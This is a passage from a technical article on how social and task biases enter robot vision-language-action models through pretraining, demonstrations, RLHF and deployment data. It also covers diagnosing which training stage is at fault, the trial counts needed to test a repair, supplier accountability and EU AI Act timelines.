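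Another experiment tested missing cases, using photographs of household objects from a wide range of countries and incomes. A network pretrained on ImageNet recognised 8.4% of them, compared with 13.1% for one pretrained on a more diverse collection. Both were fine-tuned on only 128 pictures, 10% of which came from the diverse set. Doubling that share, which meant using about 13 more pictures from the diverse set, raised the ImageNet network's score to 21.7%, a larger improvement than the more diverse pretraining gave.

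Wang and Russakovsky suggest that the two studies disagree because Salman and colleagues froze layers. This explains only part of the difference, since the dog and age biases also remained after full retraining. In those cases the fine-tuning pictures contained no people, or no men, so nothing in them could correct the association. Wang and Russakovsky's face datasets always included both men and women. The results are consistent if a repair needs examples that contradict the old association, enough training on them, and layers that the training can change.

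Retraining can sometimes remove a bias even when some layers stay frozen. Wang and Russakovsky cite work by Kirichenko and co-authors, who overcame misleading correlations by retraining only the last layer, with access to about 130,000 faces. This can work if the frozen features still represent the two correlated factors separately.

Robots vary in how they meet these conditions. The arm that Hundt and colleagues audited used a frozen CLIP model, which is the hardest case to correct. Most VLAs have a trainable backbone, but if a team fine-tunes on 50 demonstrations, only one or two may contradict the bias. Bridge recordings, which stopped the model from relying on the camera shortcut, help for the same reason that raising D helps in the two-weight model.

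### Cleaning the backbone first

Another approach is to remove the bias from the pretrained model before fine-tuning. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tried this with the language model RoBERTa in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. One task was to identify people's occupations from 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model recognised surgeons 1.3 times as often when their biographies had originally used "he" as when they had used "she".

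The researchers used a standard method to remove gender associations from the model's word representations before fine-tuning. It reduced the measured bias in the pretrained model, but the gap for surgeons stayed at 1.3. Even a network fine-tuned from random weights showed the same disparities. The biographies contained the same associations as the web text, so the model learned them again.

A statistical analysis across all versions of the model supported this. When the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was 10% higher, the recognition rate for women relative to men was 6.5% higher. A change in the pretrained model's bias as large as the repair's change for nurses was associated with a difference of only 0.5% in that rate.

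Steed and colleagues also tried balancing the fine-tuning data by equalising the number of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation, but the disparities barely changed. Equal numbers don't change how people write about male and female surgeons. Baksi, Singh and Joshi repeated the tests on BERT, a similar model, in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024), and also found that balancing the numbers didn't help. But when they deleted the 75 words that BERT placed closest to "he" and "she", the bias fell for every occupation.

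Similarly, demonstrations for a handover robot could include as many older people as younger ones, but if the operators moved more hesitantly with older people, the robot would still learn to hesitate with them.

Deleting examples can also prevent fine-tuning from correcting a bias. For a second task, detecting abusive comments, Steed and colleagues removed comments that mentioned particular groups from the fine-tuning data. This had little effect on the pretrained model, which still classified the single word "gay" as abusive. They suspect that it had learned this from web text. Fine-tuning couldn't correct the association without comments containing the word, just as recordings without people couldn't change b.

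In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) seem to conclude the opposite, that pretraining matters more. They studied 32 cognitive biases in language models, such as answering with a higher number after seeing a high number in the question. Most of these are task biases. They finetuned each of two pretrained models on each of two instruction datasets, with three random seeds per combination, and checked which of the resulting models had similar biases.

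Models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data. On a scale from −1 to 1 measuring how well the models form groups, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028, so neither grouping was tight. The researchers trained only a limited set of added weights, which might have increased the influence of pretraining, but they found the same pattern in fully fine-tuned versions of two other models.

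The two studies' results probably differ because their fine-tuning data covered different things. The biographies contained many gendered associations about the occupations that Steed and colleagues measured, whereas general instruction data contain little that would teach or correct a bias such as the tendency to follow an irrelevant number. In a robot-control model, the demonstrations will probably determine any bias they touch on often, and the backbone will determine the rest.

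### Knowledge insulation

Many VLAs attach a smaller network, the action expert, to the backbone to turn its features into smooth movements. The action expert starts with random weights, and Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* that its training signal can damage what the backbone has already learned. When they told a robot running a π0 model trained this way to put a spoon in a bin, it picked up a piece of rubbish instead.

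Knowledge insulation blocks that signal, so the action expert can read the backbone's features but can't change them. The backbone learns by predicting the demonstrated movements as action tokens, which are codes it outputs the same way it outputs words, and by continuing to train on images and text from the web. When Driess and colleagues froze the backbone instead, performance fell to 0% because the backbone had never been trained to represent robot movements.

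An insulated backbone can therefore still change during training. In the two-weight model, b can change whenever a demonstration shows a person without a mug, because predicting the action tokens produces an error. But the web data may push b back up. If the demonstrations and the web data pushed equally hard on b, it would settle at 0.5. A large network can avoid some of this conflict by using different weights for describing pictures and for moving.

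The technique cannot distinguish useful knowledge from harmful associations, so it could also preserve social bias. This is only an inference, because Driess and colleagues measured task performance and instruction following, not how robots treated different people. There does not seem to be such a test of any later model either. Task biases from the demonstrations can clearly survive. Driess and colleagues acknowledge that their robots still sometimes ignored instructions, probably because of correlations in the training data.

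A more recent paper, *FineART* (Choghari, Kooijmans and colleagues, 2026), found smaller benefits. It compared two-armed robot policies based on π0.5 that were trained with and without insulation. When training also included labels for each step of a task, average success on six tasks was 28.0% with insulation and 24.7% without. When those labels were left out, it was 26.0% with insulation and 17.3% without. These percentages are consistent with 25 attempts per task, which would make the first difference five successes out of 150 attempts.

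### Why neutral feedback can preserve a biased policy

Suppose two people ask the handover robot for a mug at the same time, one standing and one in a wheelchair. After fine-tuning, the robot serves the standing person first 90% of the time. The judges think both orders are equally good, and the reward model correctly gives them the same score. RLHF will then leave the 90/10 split as it is.

The cause is the penalty for departing from the reference policy. Training maximises the average of

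reward − β × log(new probability / reference probability)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. At the best solution, shifting a little probability from one option to another can't improve the total. This requires the expression above to have the same value for every option. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the full derivation, and the result is the formula behind the drawer calculation:

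new probability ∝ reference probability × exp(reward / β)

Dividing one option by the other gives a simpler form:

new odds = old odds × exp(reward difference / β)

With equal rewards, the last factor is 1 and the odds stay at 9 to 1. To reach 50/50, the neglected option needs a reward advantage of β × ln 9, which is 1.10 when β is 0.5. Under the Bradley-Terry model, judges would have to prefer serving the person in the wheelchair 75% of the time to produce that advantage, even if they want equal treatment.

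| Split before RLHF | Reward advantage needed for 50/50 (β = 0.5) | How often judges must prefer the neglected option |
|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 0.20 | 55% |
| 90/10 | 1.10 | 75% |
| 99/1 | 2.30 | 91% |
| 99.9/0.1 | 3.45 | 97% |

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) make the general argument that this penalty passes the reference model's bias on to the policy even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. This adds to the earlier finding by Tien and colleagues that perfect labels can produce a bad reward model.

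Weakening the penalty doesn't reliably remove the bias. Suppose judges prefer serving the wheelchair user first 51% of the time, a reward difference of 0.04. With β at 0.5, the standing person still comes first 89% of the time. With β at 0.01, the figure drops to 14%, and with no penalty it drops to zero, which turns the judges' tiny preference into an absolute rule. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward itself pushes a policy towards a single outcome, and that the penalty only opposes this.

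Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty with a term that rewards variety. The ideal policy then chooses each option in proportion to exp(reward), whatever the starting split, so equal rewards give 50/50. In tests on two language models, this brought the models' choices 29% and 41% closer to the reward model's preferences. The researchers had to restrict the method to responses that resemble natural language, because the plain version no longer favours sensible text. A robot would need a similar restriction, because most possible arm movements are useless or dangerous. Matching overall preferences also wouldn't determine what a particular person needs, such as whether they want the mug on the left.

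Robot policies can be especially hard to move because operators often do a task in much the same way each time. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) shows that the penalty grows without limit as the reference policy becomes more certain. If the policy chooses a position from a bell curve with spread σ, moving its centre by a distance d costs

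β × d² / (2σ²)

Correcting the 3 cm error from the bent camera bracket carries a penalty of 1.1 × β when the spread is 2 cm, but 112.5 × β when it is 0.2 cm. The more consistently the robot makes the mistake, the larger the reward needed to correct it.

### When feedback skews an even policy

The same formula applies to the reverse case, where the demonstrations are balanced but the judges are biased. Suppose the demonstrations show a fast handover half the time and a gentle one half the time, and the two are equally good. Judges impressed by speed again pick the fast one 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward advantage of 1. With β at 1, the trained policy also makes the fast handover 73% of the time, so balancing the demonstrations hasn't prevented the bias. With β at 0.5, it does so 88% of the time, so the RLHF stage has made the bias stronger than it was in the labels.

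Repeated training can compound even a small bias. Some language-model builders periodically replace the reference policy with the latest version of the model, because a fixed one eventually stops training from making progress. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes this method. If a robot team did the same, training could multiply the odds of the biased choice again after every reset. With β at 0.5, a biased reward advantage of 0.2 moves an evenly split policy to 60/40. If each round reached its optimum before the next reset, five rounds would move it to 88/12, while with a fixed reference policy it would stay at 60/40.

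### Repairs that hide a bias

Feedback training can also change how a model answers direct questions without changing the underlying association. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave language models short texts in African American English or Standardized American English and asked what the writer was like. The prompts never mentioned race. In imaginary trials where the text was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the speakers of African American English and 62.1% of the speakers of Standardized American English.

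The researchers compared GPT-3, which was trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which was trained with it, to see what the feedback had changed. They rated the adjectives each model associated with African Americans on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| How the model learned about the person | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | p-value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt named the group | 0.22 | 1.05 | under 0.001 |
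| The text was in the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 | 0.6 |

In the model trained with human feedback, the open stereotypes were much more positive, but the hidden ones were not significantly different. Hofmann and colleagues write that models trained this way have stronger hidden prejudice, but their comparison doesn't establish this (p = 0.3). The two models may also differ in ways other than feedback. It is safer to conclude that the training made the open stereotypes more positive and had no clear effect on the hidden ones.

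Their explanation is that common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. Recordings without people have the same problem, because training can't correct an association that none of its examples involve.

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports a stronger effect, with alignment training increasing hidden bias. When the context was ambiguous, the aligned models represented race less in their early layers than unaligned models did, and the researchers think the models' safeguards were not triggered as a result. Strengthening the models' representation of race reduced the bias, which is another reason to doubt that a robot becomes fair by ignoring characteristics such as race.

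Some repairs work in one kind of test but not in another. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), Kondapally, Smerdon and Pooja C. fine-tuned models to treat matching texts in two dialects alike. This reduced the bias for some traits when the models judged one text at a time, but the improvement didn't hold consistently when both texts appeared together. A robot could have the same problem if a team tests it with one person at a time and it later has to choose between two people reaching for the same mug.

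Prompts can have similarly shallow effects. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) used prompts to give three models different personalities. The personalities reliably changed the tone of the models' writing, but most bias scores on a word-association test stayed at or near the maximum of 1.

Hidden bias can be reduced, though. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) compares questions that name a group with questions that only hint at it. With an ordinary prompt, the bias score was 0.25 higher for hints than for names. The gap was 0.10 with a safety instruction and 0.04 with worked examples in the prompt. But even with the examples, bias about caste remained more than four times as high as bias on any other dimension. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that letting models reason before they answer also helps, but only in some cases.

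These studies make it plausible that a backbone that refuses to guess someone's job from a photograph still contains the association that would have produced the guess. Fine-tuning could correct the association if the demonstrations contradict it often enough, but would otherwise probably leave much of it in place. Task biases can also remain undetected after a repair. *RoboView-Bias* found a strong interaction between the visual factors it tested, including object colour and camera viewpoint, so a repair for colour might work from one camera position and fail from another.

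### When deployment brings the bias back

Builders can train a robot on recordings of its own use, but these recordings reflect what the robot already does. The policy in the earlier example chooses at random, offering the mug on the right 95% of the time and on the left 5%. In a population where 95% of people need it on the right, it therefore succeeds in 90.5% of handovers. The team keeps the recordings of successful handovers and retrains the robot to imitate them.

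Successful handovers on the right make up 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, of all attempts, and those on the left make up 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. Left-side handovers are therefore only 0.28% of the filtered data. After retraining, the robot's overall success rate rises from 90.5% to 94.8%, so a team that tracked only the average would see an improvement, but its success rate with people who need the mug on the left falls from 5% to 0.3%.

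This happens because the policy can't tell which side each person needs. If it could see which hand a person was holding out, the same filter would help, since every successful handover to the minority would show the correct side. Whether deployment data strengthen or weaken a bias therefore depends on what the robot can perceive and which attempts the team keeps.

People who stop using a robot also drop out of its data. The robot that succeeds with 94% of standing people and 58% of wheelchair users starts with wheelchair users as 5% of its users. If people in each group stay in proportion to how often the robot succeeds with that group, the share of wheelchair users falls to 3.1% after one round, 2.0% after two and 1.2% after three. Each new dataset then contains less of the evidence that could correct the robot.

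Corrections by operators or users can counteract both effects, because they add examples of what the robot should have done. They help least when people find it hard to step in, for example because they have painful joints.

Retraining can also undo an earlier repair. Amin and colleagues restarted each round from the pretrained model, which helped avoid drift. But if a team had corrected a bias by fine-tuning, restarting would discard the corrected weights and restore the original association. To keep the correction, the team would have to include the correcting recordings in every later round, in large enough numbers that the growing deployment data doesn't outweigh them.

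## Finding the stage at fault and checking the repair

When a robot treats people unequally or keeps making the same mistake, its builders can look for the cause by testing each stage separately. They should test the whole robot first, because a bias in one component matters only if it changes what the robot does. This procedure works for both social bias and task bias. The figures for the handover robot are again invented.

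### Reproduce the fault on the whole robot

Suppose customers complain that the robot often fails to hand mugs to people in wheelchairs. In a counterfactual test, each volunteer takes the same mug in the same room, both standing and sitting in a wheelchair, in random order. This rules out differences between people, such as grip strength, as the cause. But someone in a borrowed wheelchair may not reach the way a regular user does, so the team should test with wheelchair users too.

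If the success rates differ, the fault depends on sitting or on something that changes with it. Sitting lowers the hand and brings the chair into view, so the team should vary these separately, for example by asking standing people to hold their hands low. If the success rates don't differ, the trigger could be something the team held fixed, such as the room. In either case, this test can't identify the stage at fault.

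A team checking for bias based on appearance can't change a volunteer's face between trials. It can edit the camera frames instead, although this doesn't test the whole robot in motion.

It also helps to record where the robot went, not just whether it succeeded. In tests for ignored instructions, Fang and colleagues counted how often the gripper touched the named object. π0.5 touched it in 30.8% of attempts but completed the task in only 13.2%, so it often failed even after reaching the right object.

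### Query the backbone alone

Next, the team shows the backbone matching images of standing and seated people and prompts it to point to the open hand. If it locates standing people's hands much more reliably, pretraining may be at fault. If it does equally well with both, the backbone can locate the hand, but the policy may still fail to use that information.

To check for social bias, the team can compare the probabilities the model gives to possible answers. In *Ask Me Again Differently*, a 2025 study of vision-language models, the probability of "Yes" was above average for people with darker skin on more than 80% of negative personality traits.

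A biased answer from the backbone is limited evidence that the robot will act with bias, because the question may have invited the answer. In one of their tests with edited faces, Chen and colleagues told the models to approximate how people in society judge others by appearance, even if those judgments reflect stereotypes. A model that complies has learned the stereotype, but a robot built on that model might not act on it. An unbiased answer doesn't rule out the backbone as a source of bias, since the features that the policy uses could still contain the stereotype.

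Swapping the backbone is also inconclusive. Liu and colleagues found that their delivery robot favoured the same person with all three models they tried. If a gap remains after the swap, both backbones may have the same bias, or the model may have learned it from the demonstrations.

### Look for the correlation in the demonstrations

The recording log shows how many recipients were seated and whether factors such as room or camera height varied with the task. A missing group or a strong correlation means the policy could have learned the fault from the demonstrations. To check, the team tests the finished robot with only the suspected cue changed, as with the lowered camera in the earlier wheelchair example.

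Even a clear result doesn't prove that the demonstrations are the only cause. Pretraining may have made the shortcut easier to learn, and human feedback may have failed to remove it. There may also be a correlation with something nobody recorded, even if the log contains no suspicious patterns.

### Test the policy from before RLHF

If the team has saved the policy from before RLHF, it can repeat the whole-robot test on that version. A gap that appears only in the later policy suggests that the bias entered during the feedback stage. If both versions show a gap of the same size, the bias more likely entered earlier. Feedback still failed to correct it, perhaps because neutral judges and the penalty for change left the old behaviour in place.

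The earlier policy may also show the fault too rarely for the test to detect. If it presses a mug against someone's chest once in 200 handovers, a test of 100 handovers has a 61% chance of missing the fault. RLHF could then make the behaviour common, and the team would wrongly conclude that RLHF had created it. For a robot trained without RLHF, the equivalent comparison is between the policies before and after any training that used rewards or quality labels.

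### Compare reward scores with independent judgments

The team then collects good and bad handovers, including some by the final policy. People who didn't supply the training labels judge these handovers, ideally with a full view of each one and reports from the recipients. The reward model scores the same handovers.

| The reward model prefers | Main suspects | What this can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
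| The bad handover | Labels or reward fitting | A further fault in an earlier stage |
| The good handover, but the policy still fails | Policy training or an earlier stage | A reward model that scores this failure above other failures |

If the reward model prefers the bad handover and the original labels also favour bad handovers, the labels are a likely source of the problem. Labels that favour good handovers suggest a problem in fitting the reward model instead. The exception in the second row matters because, in the drawer experiment, training made wrong-drawer failures more common even though successes scored slightly higher.

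Tien and colleagues could make this comparison cleanly because they had a policy trained on the true reward. A robotics team usually has no such policy and may have to use handovers steered by a person. These handovers could also differ in speed and smoothness, and the reward model might score them higher for that reason instead. The independent judges could also miss the same problems as the original ones.

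### Repair the stages separately and together

These tests show which stages may be causing the bias, and a repair experiment can check whether they are. For example, if the team suspects both the demonstrations and the preference labels, it can train four versions of the robot and measure each one's success rate with standing people and wheelchair users.

| Version | Standing | In a wheelchair | Gap |
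|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Demonstrations repaired | 90% | 75% | 15 points |
| Labels repaired | 90% | 76% | 14 points |
| Both repaired | 90% | 87% | 3 points |

Repairing the demonstrations alone closes 5 points of the 20-point gap, and repairing the labels alone closes 6. Repairing both closes 17 points and leaves 3, which is more than the 11 points they would close if their effects simply added up.

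The extra 6 points come from an interaction between the stages, since each repair works much better once the other is in place. With the old demonstrations, the robot almost never tries a low handover, so RLHF with the repaired labels has little good behaviour to reward. With the new demonstrations and the old labels, the robot can make low handovers, but RLHF discourages them.

This is why nobody can divide the blame neatly. If the team repairs the demonstrations first, that repair gets credit for 5 points and the label repair for 12. If the team repairs the labels first, the label repair gets 6 and the demonstration repair 11. Averaging the two orders gives 8 points to the demonstrations and 9 to the labels, which add up to 17, but this split is a convention. Neither average is the gain the team should expect from making that repair alone.

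*AI Supply Chains* (2025) compares AI components to ingredients blended into a soup, because their separate effects are hard to recover from the result. A team that controls the training can at least rerun it with different components, but a customer who buys the finished robot can't.

### How many trials the evidence takes

The four success rates above are true rates, which a real team could only estimate. To compare two groups with success rates p₁ and p₂, a standard formula gives the number of trials needed in each group:

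n = (1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For rates of 90% and 80%, the formula gives (0.99 + 0.42)² / 0.01, or about 199 trials per group.

| Success rates | Gap | Trials per group |
|---|---|---|
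| 94% and 58% | 36 points | 21 |
| 90% and 70% | 20 points | 62 |
| 90% and 80% | 10 points | 199 |
| 90% and 87% | 3 points | 1,774 |

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) puts the typical number of trials in a robotics study at only 20 to 40, which is enough to find only a very large gap. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) found that only 70 of 113 papers on robot hands stated how many trials a success rate was based on. With ten trials and a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points, according to the simulated benchmark *RoboLab* (2026).

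Explaining what caused a gap takes much more evidence than showing that a repair reduced it. In the repair experiment, about 137 trials per group for each version would be enough to show that the two repairs together reduced the gap, or 548 trials in total across the original and fully repaired versions. Showing that the extra 6 points are real would take about 2,300 trials per group for each of the four versions, more than 18,000 in total. A team with a limited budget should therefore test the combined repair first and measure each repair's contribution only if it has a good reason to.

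These calculations assume independent trials, but repeated handovers to the same person tend to have similar outcomes. If 20 people each receive ten mugs, and differences between people account for a fifth of the variation in outcomes, the 200 trials provide only as much information as about 71 independent ones. Recruiting more people therefore adds more information than repeating the test with the same few.

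With a sequential test, the team can stop running trials early when the difference is large. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) describes a method that adapts the number of trials to how hard the comparison is. The team must choose the stopping rule in advance, since stopping whenever the result looks good produces too many false positives.

### Simulation as a substitute

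Simulated trials take little effort to run, but they help only if the simulated robot fails in the same ways as the real one. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared five VLAs on nine tabletop tasks, in three simulators and on a real arm. It scored how closely each simulator's ranking of the models matched the real ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The average scores were 0.70 for REALM, 0.58 for VLA-Arena and 0.40 for SIMPLER.

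An average can hide a complete failure on one kind of test. VLA-Arena ranked the models perfectly when the researchers changed the wording of instructions, but its ranking score was 0 when they changed the lighting or image quality. It also made layout changes look more harmful than unfamiliar objects, but unfamiliar objects were more harmful on the real robot, so a team relying on it could have repaired the less serious weakness. The evidence is limited because a random ordering of five models would score 0.7 or higher about 12% of the time.

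Briefly fine-tuning the models in REALM raised its average from 0.70 to 0.88, but according to the paper, too much fine-tuning can hide how poorly a model performs under new conditions. In a bias test, fine-tuning could also remove or add the fault the team is looking for, because it changes the policy under examination.

None of these comparisons varied the person in front of the robot. A simulator for handovers would need realistic hands, postures and reactions, and errors in these could affect one group more than another. Simulators that generate video don't need each scene built by hand, but *RoboWorld* (2026) notes that errors in the generated video can accumulate over long tasks and bias the scores.

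Badithela and colleagues combine simulated and real trials using the same subtraction that corrects a machine judge with human labels. Suppose the robot succeeds in 84% of simulated handovers to seated people, and repeating 100 of them on the real robot shows that the simulator overestimates success by 12 points. The corrected estimate is then 72%. The team testing the robot would have to calculate a separate correction for standing people, because the simulator may overestimate success more for one group than for the other.

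In the experiments, the method needed modestly fewer real trials (20% to 25%) for similar precision, and it gave no benefit when the simulator was too unlike reality. Simulation is therefore better for finding suspicious cases than for certifying that a gap has gone.

### Check that the repair works and lasts

A repair can pass the original test because the team kept adjusting the robot until it did, so the final check should use rooms, people and wordings that were not used in the diagnosis or repair. *Humanoid Factors* recommends checking fairness across dimensions including age, disability, accent and language. Accent matters for any robot that takes spoken instructions, because the robot can misunderstand what a person says before it needs its camera.

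The team should again report each group's success rate along with the gap, and repeat the robot's ordinary tasks to check that the repair hasn't made it worse at them. If the robot will serve several people at once, some tests should make it choose between them.

A gap can remain even when a test finds none, particularly if the test is small. The team can instead decide beforehand how large a gap it would tolerate and test whether the real one is smaller. If the true rates are 90% and 87%, about 260 trials per group would usually be enough to show that the gap is below 10 points. Whether 10 points is acceptable depends on the harm involved, and the limit should be stricter for burns than for delays.

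Any later training stage can bring the fault back, so the team should repeat the check after each round of fine-tuning, RLHF or retraining on deployment data. The team can keep some test cases the same to detect changes, and replace others so that nobody trains the robot to pass a familiar test.

Azeem and colleagues describe a strict rule under which a system that fails a check counts as unsafe to deploy until someone has identified and reduced the root causes. The repair experiment suggests that these causes can lie in more than one stage. A company needs to show that the combined repair works, but it doesn't need to know exactly how much each stage contributed to the failure.

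### Who takes responsibility

Different organisations often supply the backbone, the demonstrations and the labels. Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 people who build AI systems at companies, at universities and on open-source projects for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2022). The participants acknowledged possible harms but usually regarded addressing them as someone else's job, at an earlier or later stage. One engineer who built translation demos from existing components didn't think dealing with bias was his job. He expected the next engineer to understand the problem and the client to bear final responsibility.

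Interviews with 27 people can't show how common this attitude is, and the study covered AI engineers in general rather than robot builders. But Azeem and colleagues see the same danger in robotics, where model developers and roboticists may each leave fairness to the other.

Interactions between stages make it easier for suppliers to shift blame. In the repair experiment, the company that supplied the demonstrations could truthfully report that fixing them closed only 5 points of the 20-point gap, and the labelling company could report that fixing its labels closed only 6. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that a risk can arise from how suppliers' technologies interact rather than from any one supplier's decision. It proposes keeping the organisation that uses the AI primarily responsible, while also holding suppliers responsible according to their contribution, knowledge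 and control.

The company that sells a household robot is best placed to run the whole-robot test. It can do the rest of the diagnosis only if its suppliers provide the recording logs, the original labels and the policy from before RLHF. It should ask for these before signing a contract, because a supplier may no longer have them by the time a customer complains.

### What European law requires

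The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to detect, prevent and correct biases that are likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. This covers both social bias and task biases that could injure someone, such as a systematic error that makes a robot spill hot tea. As of December 2026, these requirements don't yet apply.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI, which were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards, which give companies a practical way to comply, were late.

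The regulation also moved machinery, which includes robots, out of the AI Act's direct high-risk regime. Perlo and colleagues had complained in 2025 that the AI Act and the EU's machinery rules overlapped confusingly. The European Commission must now write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) lists data governance, risk management and monitoring after sale among the duties the new requirements must reflect. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards to show they comply.

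These requirements will cover only some household robots. AI counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health or safety, which is probably true of a policy that hands people hot drinks, but AI used only for convenience doesn't count. High-risk status also depends on whether the product needs an outside safety assessment.

The AI Act partly addresses the problem that Widder and Nafus describe. When another company turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must generally share its documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. But this duty is not on the list of provisions that the new machinery requirements must reflect. Unless the Commission adds it, a robot maker will need to secure that cooperation in its contracts.
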